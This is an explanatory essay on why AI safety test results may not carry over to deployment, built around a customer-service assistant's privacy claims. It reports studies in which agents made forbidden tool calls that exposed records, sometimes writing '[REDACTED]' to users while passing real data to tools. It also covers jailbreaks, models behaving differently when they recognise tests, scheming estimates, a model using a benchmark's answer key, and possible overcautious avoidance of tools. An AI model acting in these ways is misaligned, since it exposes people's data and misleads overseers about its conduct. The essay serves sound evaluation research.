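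A few material postulates about the assistant are about as good as the one about bismuth. Two copies of the same model with the same settings are the same program with the same learned parameters. Their individual replies can differ because of deliberate randomness and small numerical differences between machines, but their disclosure rates should be nearly the same, so a result from one server generally carries over to another. If the account database has access rules, they support a claim about every record the assistant cannot reach. To extend a result from written replies to tool calls, the maker would need to assume something like "models trained in this way treat a disclosure in a tool call as they treat one in a reply". Nobody has shown that this is true of language models in general, and the *MPCI-Bench* result is evidence against it.

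Norton's theory is useful in practice because it ties the risk of an inference to a specific assumption that someone can investigate, though it does not by itself make the inference safer. For example, a tester can compare disclosures in tool calls with disclosures in replies, but cannot check a claim as general as "the results should generalise".

One objection is that the maker would learn the material postulate by induction too, which would require another postulate, and so on. Norton accepts this regress as the ordinary way scientific facts support one another, and he leaves open where it ends. Supporting facts are plentiful in chemistry but soon run out for a new model, because much of what researchers know about how training affects behaviour comes from earlier models. Applying that knowledge to the new model requires assuming that it resembles them, which is line 2 again.

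The philosopher Daniel Steel (2005), in *The Facts of the Matter*, raises a different objection to Norton, arguing that the central disputes about induction concern which standards and aims are proper rather than material facts. AI evaluation has such disputes too. Two reviewers could agree on everything known about the assistant and still disagree about whether that is enough, because one worries more about leaked records and the other about delaying a useful product.

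### Mechanisms and their stability

Toxicologists often have to extrapolate because they cannot ethically run the experiment they want. Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, begins with such cases. Aflatoxins, a group of toxic compounds, cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice, and it would be unethical to feed them to people to find out which animal better predicts the effect in humans.

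The easy policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott points out that this perversely makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about either population. It would be better to check first that the two populations are alike in the relevant ways, but a researcher extrapolating from rats to humans who knew enough about humans to check this might not need the rats, a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

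His solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which the cause produces the effect in the animal, then compare it with humans only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. With aflatoxins, one such step is how the body metabolises the compound. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a late stage, while rats and humans do not. Experiments on human cells also showed the same kind of mutation that researchers had found in rats. The rat was therefore the better model, although nobody had observed the whole process in a human.

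A similar comparison for the assistant would separate the steps needed to avoid a disclosure: recognising that a record belongs to someone else, treating that as a reason to withhold it, and acting accordingly. If the assistant recognises ownership equally well with and without tools but ignores it when filling in a tool call, the difference arises after the first step. AI developers also have an advantage over toxicologists, because they can build a copy of the website with invented accounts and observe the assistant there. The circle remains for settings that nobody can reproduce, such as those involving attacks no one has thought of yet.

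Introducing a system can also change the process that researchers traced. Steel's example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice crops a year. Villagers were better off at first. But double-cropping required faster harvesting, so landowners rented machines, which reduced poorer villagers' wages and undermined the customs that tied them to the landowners. Giving the assistant tools could have a similar effect, since customers who discover that it can open accounts will start asking it to.

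The philosopher James Woodward calls a causal relationship invariant to the extent that it continues to hold as other things change. He allows that a relationship can be invariant within one domain and have exceptions outside it. His post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* contrasts two examples. Shooting someone through the heart at close range would cause death in almost any weather and whatever the victim's income. Dropping a piece of paper from a tall building causes it to land in a particular spot, but a slightly different wind would have put it elsewhere. Woodward describes more invariant relationships as more "exportable" to new situations.

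Invariance comes in degrees, and a tester can measure some of it by deliberately changing the background. In *CRMArena-Pro*, the instruction to decline confidential requests still affected GPT-4o in longer conversations, but apparently less than in single-turn chats. This result covers only one change of background, so it doesn't measure the instruction's effect in Spanish or with a different set of tools.

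### What training and internal structure can show

Norton would ask for a true general fact about models of this kind, Steel for a comparison of the steps that produce the behaviour, and Woodward for evidence that the behaviour survives relevant changes. Developers have two sources of such evidence besides further behavioural tests.

Developers know how they trained the model. If the training data included many chats in which the assistant had tools and was rewarded for not revealing other customers' details, the rival hypothesis becomes less likely. But several different habits can earn the same reward, so knowing what was rewarded doesn't establish which habit the model learned. For example, if every private record in training was labelled "confidential", an assistant that had learned to leave out anything with that label would have scored well.

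Developers can also examine or alter a model's internal computations, which comes closest to the process tracing Steel has in mind, but the results also have a limited domain. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) intervened inside a model to test whether an operation carries over between symbolic systems with the same structure, such as sixteen integers and sixteen letters. The evidence supports a result for only one candidate operation, in one range of layers of one version of one model. The paper lists conclusions that readers should not draw, including that the finding holds for other models or for all domains and operations. Respect for privacy is more diffuse than the step from one letter to the next, and is likely to be much harder to trace.

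Both kinds of evidence can make particular rivals less plausible, but neither gives the maker a fact that covers every untested chat the way "bismuth is an element" covers every unmelted sample.

### Assumptions a developer would have to declare

If a bridging assumption is unavoidable, a regulator can at least require developers to state it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose this for claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They list three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones. Three of the seven repeat the earlier three for future threats and for precursor capabilities, the milder abilities that are supposed to appear before a dangerous one. That leaves seven distinct assumptions:

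| Assumption | What could count against it | What only argument can support |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | Someone finds a new threat | None is missing |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task | A model fails the test task but succeeds at a safe imitation of the real one | There is no other route to the harm |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Another team gets a better result | No unknown method would do better |
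| Precursor capabilities must come first | An earlier model gained the abilities in a different order | The next model will keep the order |
| Enough training computation separates precursor from danger | Both appear between two consecutive tests | There will be no sudden jump |
| Developers track everything that increases capability | An audit finds an untracked change | The list of factors is complete |
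| Forecasts are accurate enough | Past forecasts missed | A good record will continue for new kinds of model |

Tests can refute each of these assumptions, and an assumption gains some support if it survives many attempts to refute it. But no test result proves any of them, because each extends to threats, methods or models that nobody has examined.

Barnett and Thiergart call the assumption about test tasks "proxy task validity". A model's failure at a proxy task shows that it cannot do the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Resembling the dangerous task is not enough. For the assistant, a planted record is a sound proxy only if an assistant that would leak real accounts would also leak the planted one. It might not do so if the planted record looked artificial.

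Barnett and Thiergart think the first three assumptions may be justifiable for misuse by people. Testers need to find the threats and methods that malicious actors could find, and they can have advantages such as access to versions without safety training. The same assumptions are much harder to justify for a system that causes harm on its own. It might find a route that no human would consider, or perform badly on purpose, and testers have no human standard for judging whether they have tried hard enough.

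Of the assumptions specific to forecasting, they regard tracking the inputs as feasible. They found no rigorous justification for assuming that precursors are necessary or for assumptions about the size of the gap, and wrote in 2024 that forecasts had no track record. Pre-release forecasts by Williams and colleagues have since provided a short one, but it covers rates of misbehaviour across three releases, not dangerous capabilities.

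They propose that third-party experts review the declared assumptions, and that regulators stop development when a developer cannot adequately justify them. Given their verdicts, a strict regulator would probably halt much frontier development immediately. Someone who opposes such a halt can still support requiring developers to disclose their assumptions, which would show buyers and regulators what the safety claim depends on.

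### How much to claim

The most cautious policy is to make claims only about the cases the testers sampled. Barnett and Thiergart come close to this policy when they write that inferences beyond the specific tests are inappropriate without justified assumptions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recommends similar restraint for psychological research on language models, where researchers can often claim only that a change has a certain effect "under this exact wording". This policy keeps developers from presenting a guess as a finding, which matters because much of the harm from a wrong guess falls on customers.

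Taken literally, however, the policy permits no predictions, since nobody has sampled next week's chats. It must at least allow claims about further chats of the same kind, and someone must then decide which chats count as the same kind. The test chats shared countless features, including the month they took place and the office where the testers sat. Leaving those features out of the description of the tested domain is a judgement that they do not matter, so line 2 is needed within the tested domain too. Barnett and Thiergart avoid the extreme version by allowing wider inferences when a developer can justify the assumptions.

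Norton, Steel and Woodward, in different ways, support claiming more where there is knowledge of what produces the behaviour. The maker can then make a strong claim about records that the database keeps out of the assistant's reach and a weak one about records the assistant can open. But a plausible account of a mechanism may omit the part that fails. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools based their answers on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. A model can retrieve a real document and still report it incorrectly. Reserving strong claims for cases where the mechanism is known can also be too strict. Williams and colleagues often predicted rates of misbehaviour well by replaying similar conversations, without explaining why the model misbehaved.

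Others would treat broad generalisation as the default, because training tends to produce general dispositions. People constantly send language models new requests, and the models usually respond sensibly, which would be hard to explain if they had learned a separate habit for each kind of chat. On this view, anyone who suspects that the assistant's discretion in chat does not extend to its tool use should give a reason. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that every learner needs an inductive bias. Defenders can add that a sceptic who rejects this default is therefore relying on some other assumption.

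But the same paper notes that people commonly justify an inductive bias by its past successes, which is a further induction. The default also resembles simple induction and, like it, perversely rewards ignorance. A more serious objection is that a disposition can be general without being the one the developer named. The clean chats may reflect a disposition to protect data, or a disposition to decline when someone asks for another person's details. Both would hold across topics, languages and phrasings. But if the assistant is filling in a form for a courier company from text that includes a neighbour's address, and nobody has asked for anything private, only the first disposition would lead it to withhold the address.

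The default is therefore more reasonable when the topic changes than when tools are added. A new topic leaves the assistant's task largely unchanged, while tools let the assistant disclose data that nobody has requested, so it has no request to refuse. The maker could test for this with a few hundred courier forms and invented neighbours. Finding no disclosures would be evidence against the rival disposition, whereas another thousand refusals would not.

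## How well measured behaviour has carried over to new settings

Researchers can test a bridging assumption by measuring a behaviour in one domain and then in another. They have done this for exam questions, ordinary chats, tool use and laboratory work, and the results have varied widely.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one source of difficulty in a question from 0 to 5 or more. For instance, a puzzle about overlapping categories might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. Other rubrics cover fields of knowledge, how unusual a question is, and how much work it involves. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108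 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires more of the second ability than the model has. For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using each question's ratings and a measure of how hard its answer is to guess.

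They scored a predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from the predictor's training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates grew from about one percentage point to four.

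Another predictor, a Llama model trained on the text of the questions, also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks. Its score fell to 0.79 on withheld tasks and much further on withheld benchmarks. The results on familiar tasks could not have shown which predictor would do better on new tasks and benchmarks. The rubrics probably did better because they describe what makes a question hard, while a predictor trained on text can also learn wording peculiar to one benchmark.

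The decline on withheld benchmarks was between 0.05 and 0.11 for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and between 0.01 and 0.06 for the others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that this happened because some benchmarks combine demands in ways the others do not, leaving the predictor with no similar cases to learn from, and because few questions were hard enough to show where the strongest models fail. They expect better coverage to restore most of the accuracy, but have not shown this.

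These are good results for capability on written questions with known answers. The benchmarks contain little social interaction and no navigation, and the study did not examine cases where a model could answer but might withhold the answer. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier.

### The valid operating range

A predictor of success can also help a developer decide where not to use a system. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's valid operating range as the set of cases in which someone can reliably foresee that the system will be correct and safe. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly mainly on winding roads, so a passenger can look at the route and decide whether to get in. Two others fail in no obvious pattern, so their passengers have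 only the average to base that decision on.

An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives a formal definition. Each case is a combination of a task, a system and a user. The range is the largest set of cases that satisfies two conditions:

average validity ≥ ω

average prediction error ≤ σ

Validity can be correctness, safety or any other measurable outcome. The developer chooses ω, the lowest acceptable performance, and σ, the largest acceptable error in predicting performance. Without ω, a system that always failed would qualify, because its failures are perfectly predictable. σ excludes cases in which the system may well succeed but nobody can tell beforehand.

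In one application, researchers predicted when four versions of GPT-3 would fail at converting messy data into a standard format. When the models attempted every task, 55.2% of their answers were correct. Refusing tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, which raised the share of correct answers to 69.2%. Nearly a third of the remaining answers were still wrong, so a developer who wanted a safe range of tasks would need a much higher threshold and would lose more correct answers.

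Predictions based on an agent's average success do not always improve much when they also use the features of each case. In a competition for agents that navigate a simulated environment, predictors that used only each agent's average success had a Brier score of 0.176. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Adding the reward's size, distance and position improved the score to 0.154, and using every available feature improved it only to 0.148.

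Ordinary users are poor judges of where an AI system will be reliable. Zhou, Casares and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people predicted when a system would succeed. The participants' average Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.25, which anyone could achieve by answering "50%" every time, while a calibrated predictor scored 0.15. People distrusted the system after one mistake on a question that seemed easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. A developer therefore cannot leave it to customers to work out where a product is reliable.

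A scope claim could use a valid operating range as its claimed domain, so that evidence rather than marketing sets the limits. But the predictor also learns from tested cases, so claiming that it is accurate elsewhere requires a separate bridging assumption. Its training data must also include failures. The customer-service assistant's 1,000 chats contain none, so a predictor trained on them could learn only to predict success everywhere.

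### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues, who replayed ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models, also compared their method with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real user messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For disallowed content such as harassment, they checked whether each method correctly predicted that a problem would become more or less common with the next model. Where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replaying was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

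Two of the misses show that a test of hard cases can mislead. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 gave any unsafe replies to the challenging prompts about extremism, but in real use such replies rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. For violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe replies in the test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Testers still need hard cases to find out how badly a model can fail, but a change in the failure rate on those cases may be weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

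The evidence for the new method is weaker than "12 of 13" suggests. OpenAI's announcement describes its GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning recorded in advance. The researchers did file forecasts before the release, but afterwards they improved the simulation and filed new ones, without having looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts of actual rates were more accurate than those based on Challenging Prompts in 7 of 9 categories, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). After the researchers corrected errors in the data, the revised forecasts were more accurate in 6 of 9. Most of the 13 directional cases come from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed in retrospect.

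Williams and colleagues also excluded Enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Even in the conversations they included, the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more over the weeks of a single release than between one release and the next. Changes to the system prompt during a release may explain some of this variation. A developer who reports a single rate "in production" is therefore averaging a rate that changes over time.

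Tool use is harder to replay than text because the model's next step depends on what a tool returns. An unreleased model cannot safely run commands on live systems, so the researchers had a second language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. A third model was given a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help. That share rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. The result is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, but a convincing simulation can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

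Outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations, as OpenAI's alignment blog acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, forecasts from the public data correctly identified which would misbehave more. That is better than chance, and surprisingly good for conversations with much older models, but too unreliable to establish whether a particular release is safe.

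### From refusals to tool calls

The customer-service assistant's maker assumes that a model which withholds data in its replies will also avoid accessing that data when it has tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in simulated workplaces where the tools gave access to sensitive records. The workplaces covered pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and devops (running a company's software and servers). In each area, users made seven requests for forbidden data. Five used jailbreaks (tricks to get around a model's refusals), and two were direct.

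The researchers recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final message refused the request. They also varied the system prompt. The neutral version only described the job, another also told the model to check that each action was authorised, and a third encouraged it to use its tools freely. The table gives the percentage of runs without a forbidden call. The last two columns come from runs with the neutral prompt.

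| Model | Told to check authorisation | Neutral prompt | Encouraged to use tools | Human resources | Devops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 80 | 74 | 98 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 31 | 16 | 48 | 38 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57 | 33 | 24 | 50 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 | 21 | 50 | 33 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 30 | 25 | 57 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 23 | 15 | 51 | 11 |

A tester who tried Claude only on human-resources tasks would have found it almost perfectly safe and badly misjudged its safety on devops tasks. Predictions about GPT-5.2 under the other two system prompts would also have been badly wrong if they were based only on tests with the cautious one.

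Models differed in how often they refused in text but had also attempted a forbidden tool call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% of the runs in which Claude refused. When the prompt instructed models to check authorisation, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message to the user while putting the real social security number or date of birth into a tool call. An evaluator who checked only the messages would have counted those runs as careful handling of private data.

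Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The tool calls came before the final message, so a model may have looked up a record and then withheld it. Such a run contradicts the claim that the model never opens records without permission, but not the claim that it never discloses them to the user. The maker's claim that the model "protects customer data" could mean either.

Claude's high scores are also difficult to interpret. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe in 11% to 24% of them. They conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about which calls to make. That conclusion goes too far, because making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request, so excluding those runs removes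 many of the successes. To separate caution from judgement, they would need to report how often Claude used its tools when the request was legitimate.

DeepSeek is a clearer case. It became safer when the prompt encouraged it to use tools because, for unclear reasons, it then used them less. The share of runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with tool calls, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%.

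The study also doesn't directly show that a text-only safety test fails to predict tool use, because the refusals and the tool calls came from the same runs. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which Cartagena and Teixeira cite, gives more direct evidence. A GPT-4o agent that could operate a web browser pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks, though the model had refused the same requests in chat. But people had reworded the prompts for the agent, so the new wording may explain some of the difference.

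Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise that safety training has mostly shaped what models write, and that a partly separate process inside the model selects tool calls, but they have not examined the models' internal workings. In 222 of its 254 unsafe runs, Claude identified the danger in its written reasoning before going ahead. In one, it recognised a jailbreak, resolved not to cooperate, and then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary. DeepSeek often complied without any sign of hesitation. A failure to recognise danger evidently doesn't explain most of Claude's unsafe runs, though it may partly explain DeepSeek's. These counts are rough because they come from an automatic keyword search.

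Half of the requests named the tools to use and half described only the goal, but this difference in wording had a significant effect only for GPT-5.2. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied a different propensity, sycophancy, and found that the form of the prompt changed how readily models told users what they wanted to hear.

### From written answers to laboratory work

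Written biology tests leave open whether a model that answers well can help someone do laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The test did not measure whether a novice with such a model would do much better in the laboratory, though a reader could easily infer this from the scores.

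In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether access to mid-2025 models helped them complete laboratory tasks. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the full series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

If the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so one or two more successes could have reversed the order. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a completion rate nine percentage points lower with a model to one six points higher, and a six-point increase would nearly double the rate. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit for novices from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a moderate one, and it does not apply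 to later models.

The trial result also does not contradict the written scores. The written test measures whether a model can answer a well-posed question. In the laboratory, a novice first has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, and then carry out the advice by hand. A high written score shows that the model can answer the question once it is well posed, and the trial suggests that some other part of the process still failed for most novices.

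### After further training

A developer may also change the model itself. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. A 2026 follow-up paper in *Nature* reported such answers in up to half of cases.

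The researchers selected the questions, so neither figure estimates how often a retrained model would misbehave in ordinary use. The comparison with the original model is still informative because both models answered the same questions.

In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. The broad change did not appear. The model had apparently learned from the first set of examples what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write bad code. The danger was that behaviour carried over from a narrow set of tasks to almost everything. A developer who retrained the customer-service assistant on company software and then retested only its programming could miss a change in how it treats customers.

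### Which changes did most damage

These studies measure different things, so their numbers cannot be ranked against each other. *Mind the GAP* varied both the area of work and the system prompt for the same six models, which allows a direct comparison of the two. For four of the models, the gap between the safest and least safe areas was larger than the gap between the best and worst prompts. For Claude, the gaps were 49 points between areas and 21 between prompts. GPT-5.2 was the clear exception, with 36 points between areas and 57 between prompts. Testing six areas but only three prompts makes a larger gap between areas more likely. Each area also had its own tools, so the gap between areas does not reflect topic alone.

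The expectation that a disposition will survive a change of topic better than the addition of tools seems to hold for written questions, where predictions of success lost only some of their accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks. It is harder to apply once a model has tools, because a new topic may also bring new actions, and the two kinds of change become difficult to separate.

Conversation length has made less difference in the studies that tested it. In *CRMArena-Pro*, GPT-4o refused less often in longer conversations, but the change was small compared with those in the table. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Neither result covers conversations that last for hours. The software around the model mattered much more than length, accounting for most of the largest errors in the ChatGPT forecasts.

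The capability and propensity results measure different things, so they don't show that capabilities carry over better than propensities. The capability predictor's fall from 0.84 to only 0.75 on new benchmarks describes how well someone could predict the results, whereas the halving of Claude's rate of safe behaviour between human resources and devops describes how much the results varied. A model's raw scores on different benchmarks vary widely too, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues could predict much of that variation because they had rated the demands of each question.

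Capability carried over poorly in the laboratory trial, as far as the trial could detect, while propensities carried over fairly well in the ChatGPT forecasts. In both of the more successful studies, the researchers had information about the new setting before they made a prediction, either ratings of the new questions or conversations much like the ones to come. The researchers had no such information in the experiments with tools. To forecast leaks in the same way, a tester would need to rate how strongly a situation encourages leaking, for example by how useful the private data would be for the task. The propensity curves of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are a step towards such ratings, but they come from multiple-choice questions, in which a model has no tools to misuse.

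## When a model behaves differently because it is being tested

If the assistant behaves differently because it is being tested, the maker's test chats differ from customers' chats on the website in a way that matters, even if they match in topic, length, language and tools. The clean record then fits another rival hypothesis, that the assistant withholds other people's data in tests and discloses it elsewhere. More test chats could not rule this out, because they would be tests too.

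A language model can behave differently when it is being tested, because the text it receives contains signs of the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models whether each one was a test. A model's score is how often it rates a test as more test-like than a real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked, which assumes that the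 models answered honestly.

When asked whether real coding sessions were tests, six of the models also wrongly answered "test" about half the time. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test might therefore behave well in much of real use too, though the question itself may have prompted those answers.

In the reasoning they produce before answering, some models write unprompted that they may be in a test. Developers report this in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports it in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10% to 15% for the same model in behavioural audits,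 compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. The gap between the two sets of figures for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the rate depends heavily on which tests the developer counts.

A model may also register that it is being tested without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for this in Claude, Anthropic's model. One copy of Claude converts the model's internal activity at a given moment into a written explanation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, the explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned a test. In real conversations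 that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on, it was under 1%.

Anthropic warns that the explanations are sometimes wrong about text that anyone can check, so they may also be wrong about the model's reasoning. The difference between 26% and under 1% is better evidence than either figure alone, because indiscriminate errors would show up in real conversations too. But the difference is in what the model represents internally, and Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that nobody measured whether Claude's behaviour on the same tasks would have changed outside a test.

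### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a measure of that change in behaviour. The Evaluation Differential (ED) is the value of a property in test-like contexts minus its value in contexts like deployment:

ED = P_T − P_D

P can be any measurable property, such as how often the assistant discloses data. T stands for test-like contexts and D for deployment-like ones. A context includes the system prompt, the message format, the tools and any other sign of the setting. The tasks are the same in both contexts. The scorer must give identical replies the same mark in both, because otherwise the differential would partly reflect differences in scoring.

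The definition doesn't require the model to recognise that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare it with the UK AI Security Institute's work on sycophancy, where rewording a prompt as a question or a non-question changed the measured behaviour by 24 percentage points. A developer who generalised from one wording to the other would be wrong even if the model didn't know it was being tested.

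An average score cannot reveal the differential. To prove this, Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine an evaluation in which half the contexts are test-like and half are like deployment. Model 1 always shows the property in the test-like half and never in the other half. Model 2 shows it half the time everywhere:

Model 1: average = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and ED = 1 − 0 = 1

Model 2: average = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, and ED = ½ − ½ = 0

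If the property is withholding a stranger's record, Model 1 gives customers no protection, while Model 2 protects them half the time. Readers can't tell the two models apart from the overall average, however many chats it covers, but they could from separate averages for the two halves. The maker of the customer-service assistant can't report separate averages, because all 1,000 of its chats were test-like.

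In their worked example, an evaluation finds that a model schemes (pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate) in 5% of cases. The developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence indicates a differential of −20 percentage points, because the model schemes less in tests. Then:

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The test result was within the limit, but the rate in deployment is two and a half times the limit. Any differential below −5 points would have made the claim false, because the test result was only 5 points under the limit.

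The −20 is an assumption, and a real value would be hard to obtain. Measuring the rate in deployment would give the differential directly, but it would also make the subtraction unnecessary. The formula is useful when the differential comes from somewhere else, such as a sample of the tasks or an earlier version of the model. Applying that differential to the remaining tasks or to the new version then requires a further assumption that it also holds there.

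Vishwarupe and colleagues also define a normalised differential, which divides ED by the typical spread of the scores so that auditors can compare different properties. They advise reporting both figures. For rare failures, ED is much more informative. If the assistant never disclosed data in tests but did so in 1% of real chats, the normalised differential would be about −0.14, below the usual threshold for a small effect, but there would be 100,000 disclosures in ten million real chats.

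### Which claims survive

How a difference in behaviour under testing affects a claim depends on the claim's form. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, shown in the table as they apply to the assistant.

| Outcome | Kind of claim | Example | What the developer can still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Existence | The assistant can withhold a planted record | The same, for the conditions of the test |
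| Degraded | Frequency | It discloses data in 2% of long chats | The rate was 2% in tests and may differ in use |
| Inverted | Threshold, for behaviour the model can suppress | It discloses data in at most 1% of chats | The rate was under 1% in tests; the claim about use is withdrawn |
| Undetermined | Any claim whose differential nobody can estimate | It would never help a fraudster | The claim is provisional until someone finds a way to check |

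A frequency claim is more useful if we know whether testing makes the model behave better or worse. If tests can only make it behave better, a 2% disclosure rate in tests means a rate of at least 2% in use. That helps a critic of the assistant but not its maker, who needs an upper limit. The test rate would be an upper limit if tests made disclosure more likely than real use does, for instance because testers pressed harder than customers. A claim that the assistant never discloses data is a threshold claim with a limit of zero, so it is false if the assistant discloses data even slightly more often in use than in tests.

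Existence claims may be less secure than the table implies. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues keep the existence claim, that the model can do such research, and weaken only the claim about how often it succeeds. This seems too generous for the affected questions, because a correct answer to one of them shows that the model can find an answer key. The existence claim needs support from questions the model answered by doing the research.

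An evaluator can also decline to make the claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that did not issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE to decide which outcome applies. The auditor first quotes the developer's claim and specifies the behaviour, the scoring rule and any limit. The auditor then builds a set of contexts that resemble deployment and asks people to tell them apart from the test contexts, with both sets unlabelled. If people succeed, the features they used are candidates for what the model responds to. Even if they fail, the model may be responding to something people don't notice.

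Next, the auditor gathers any evidence that the model recognises the test, runs the same tasks in both sets of contexts and calculates the difference in results. Removing suspected cues one at a time shows which affect the behaviour. The audit ends with a narrower claim, printed beside the original with the reason for the change. For the maker of the customer-service model, the new claim might read: "This version disclosed no other customer's data in 1,000 single-message test chats. Its disclosure rate on the website is unknown."

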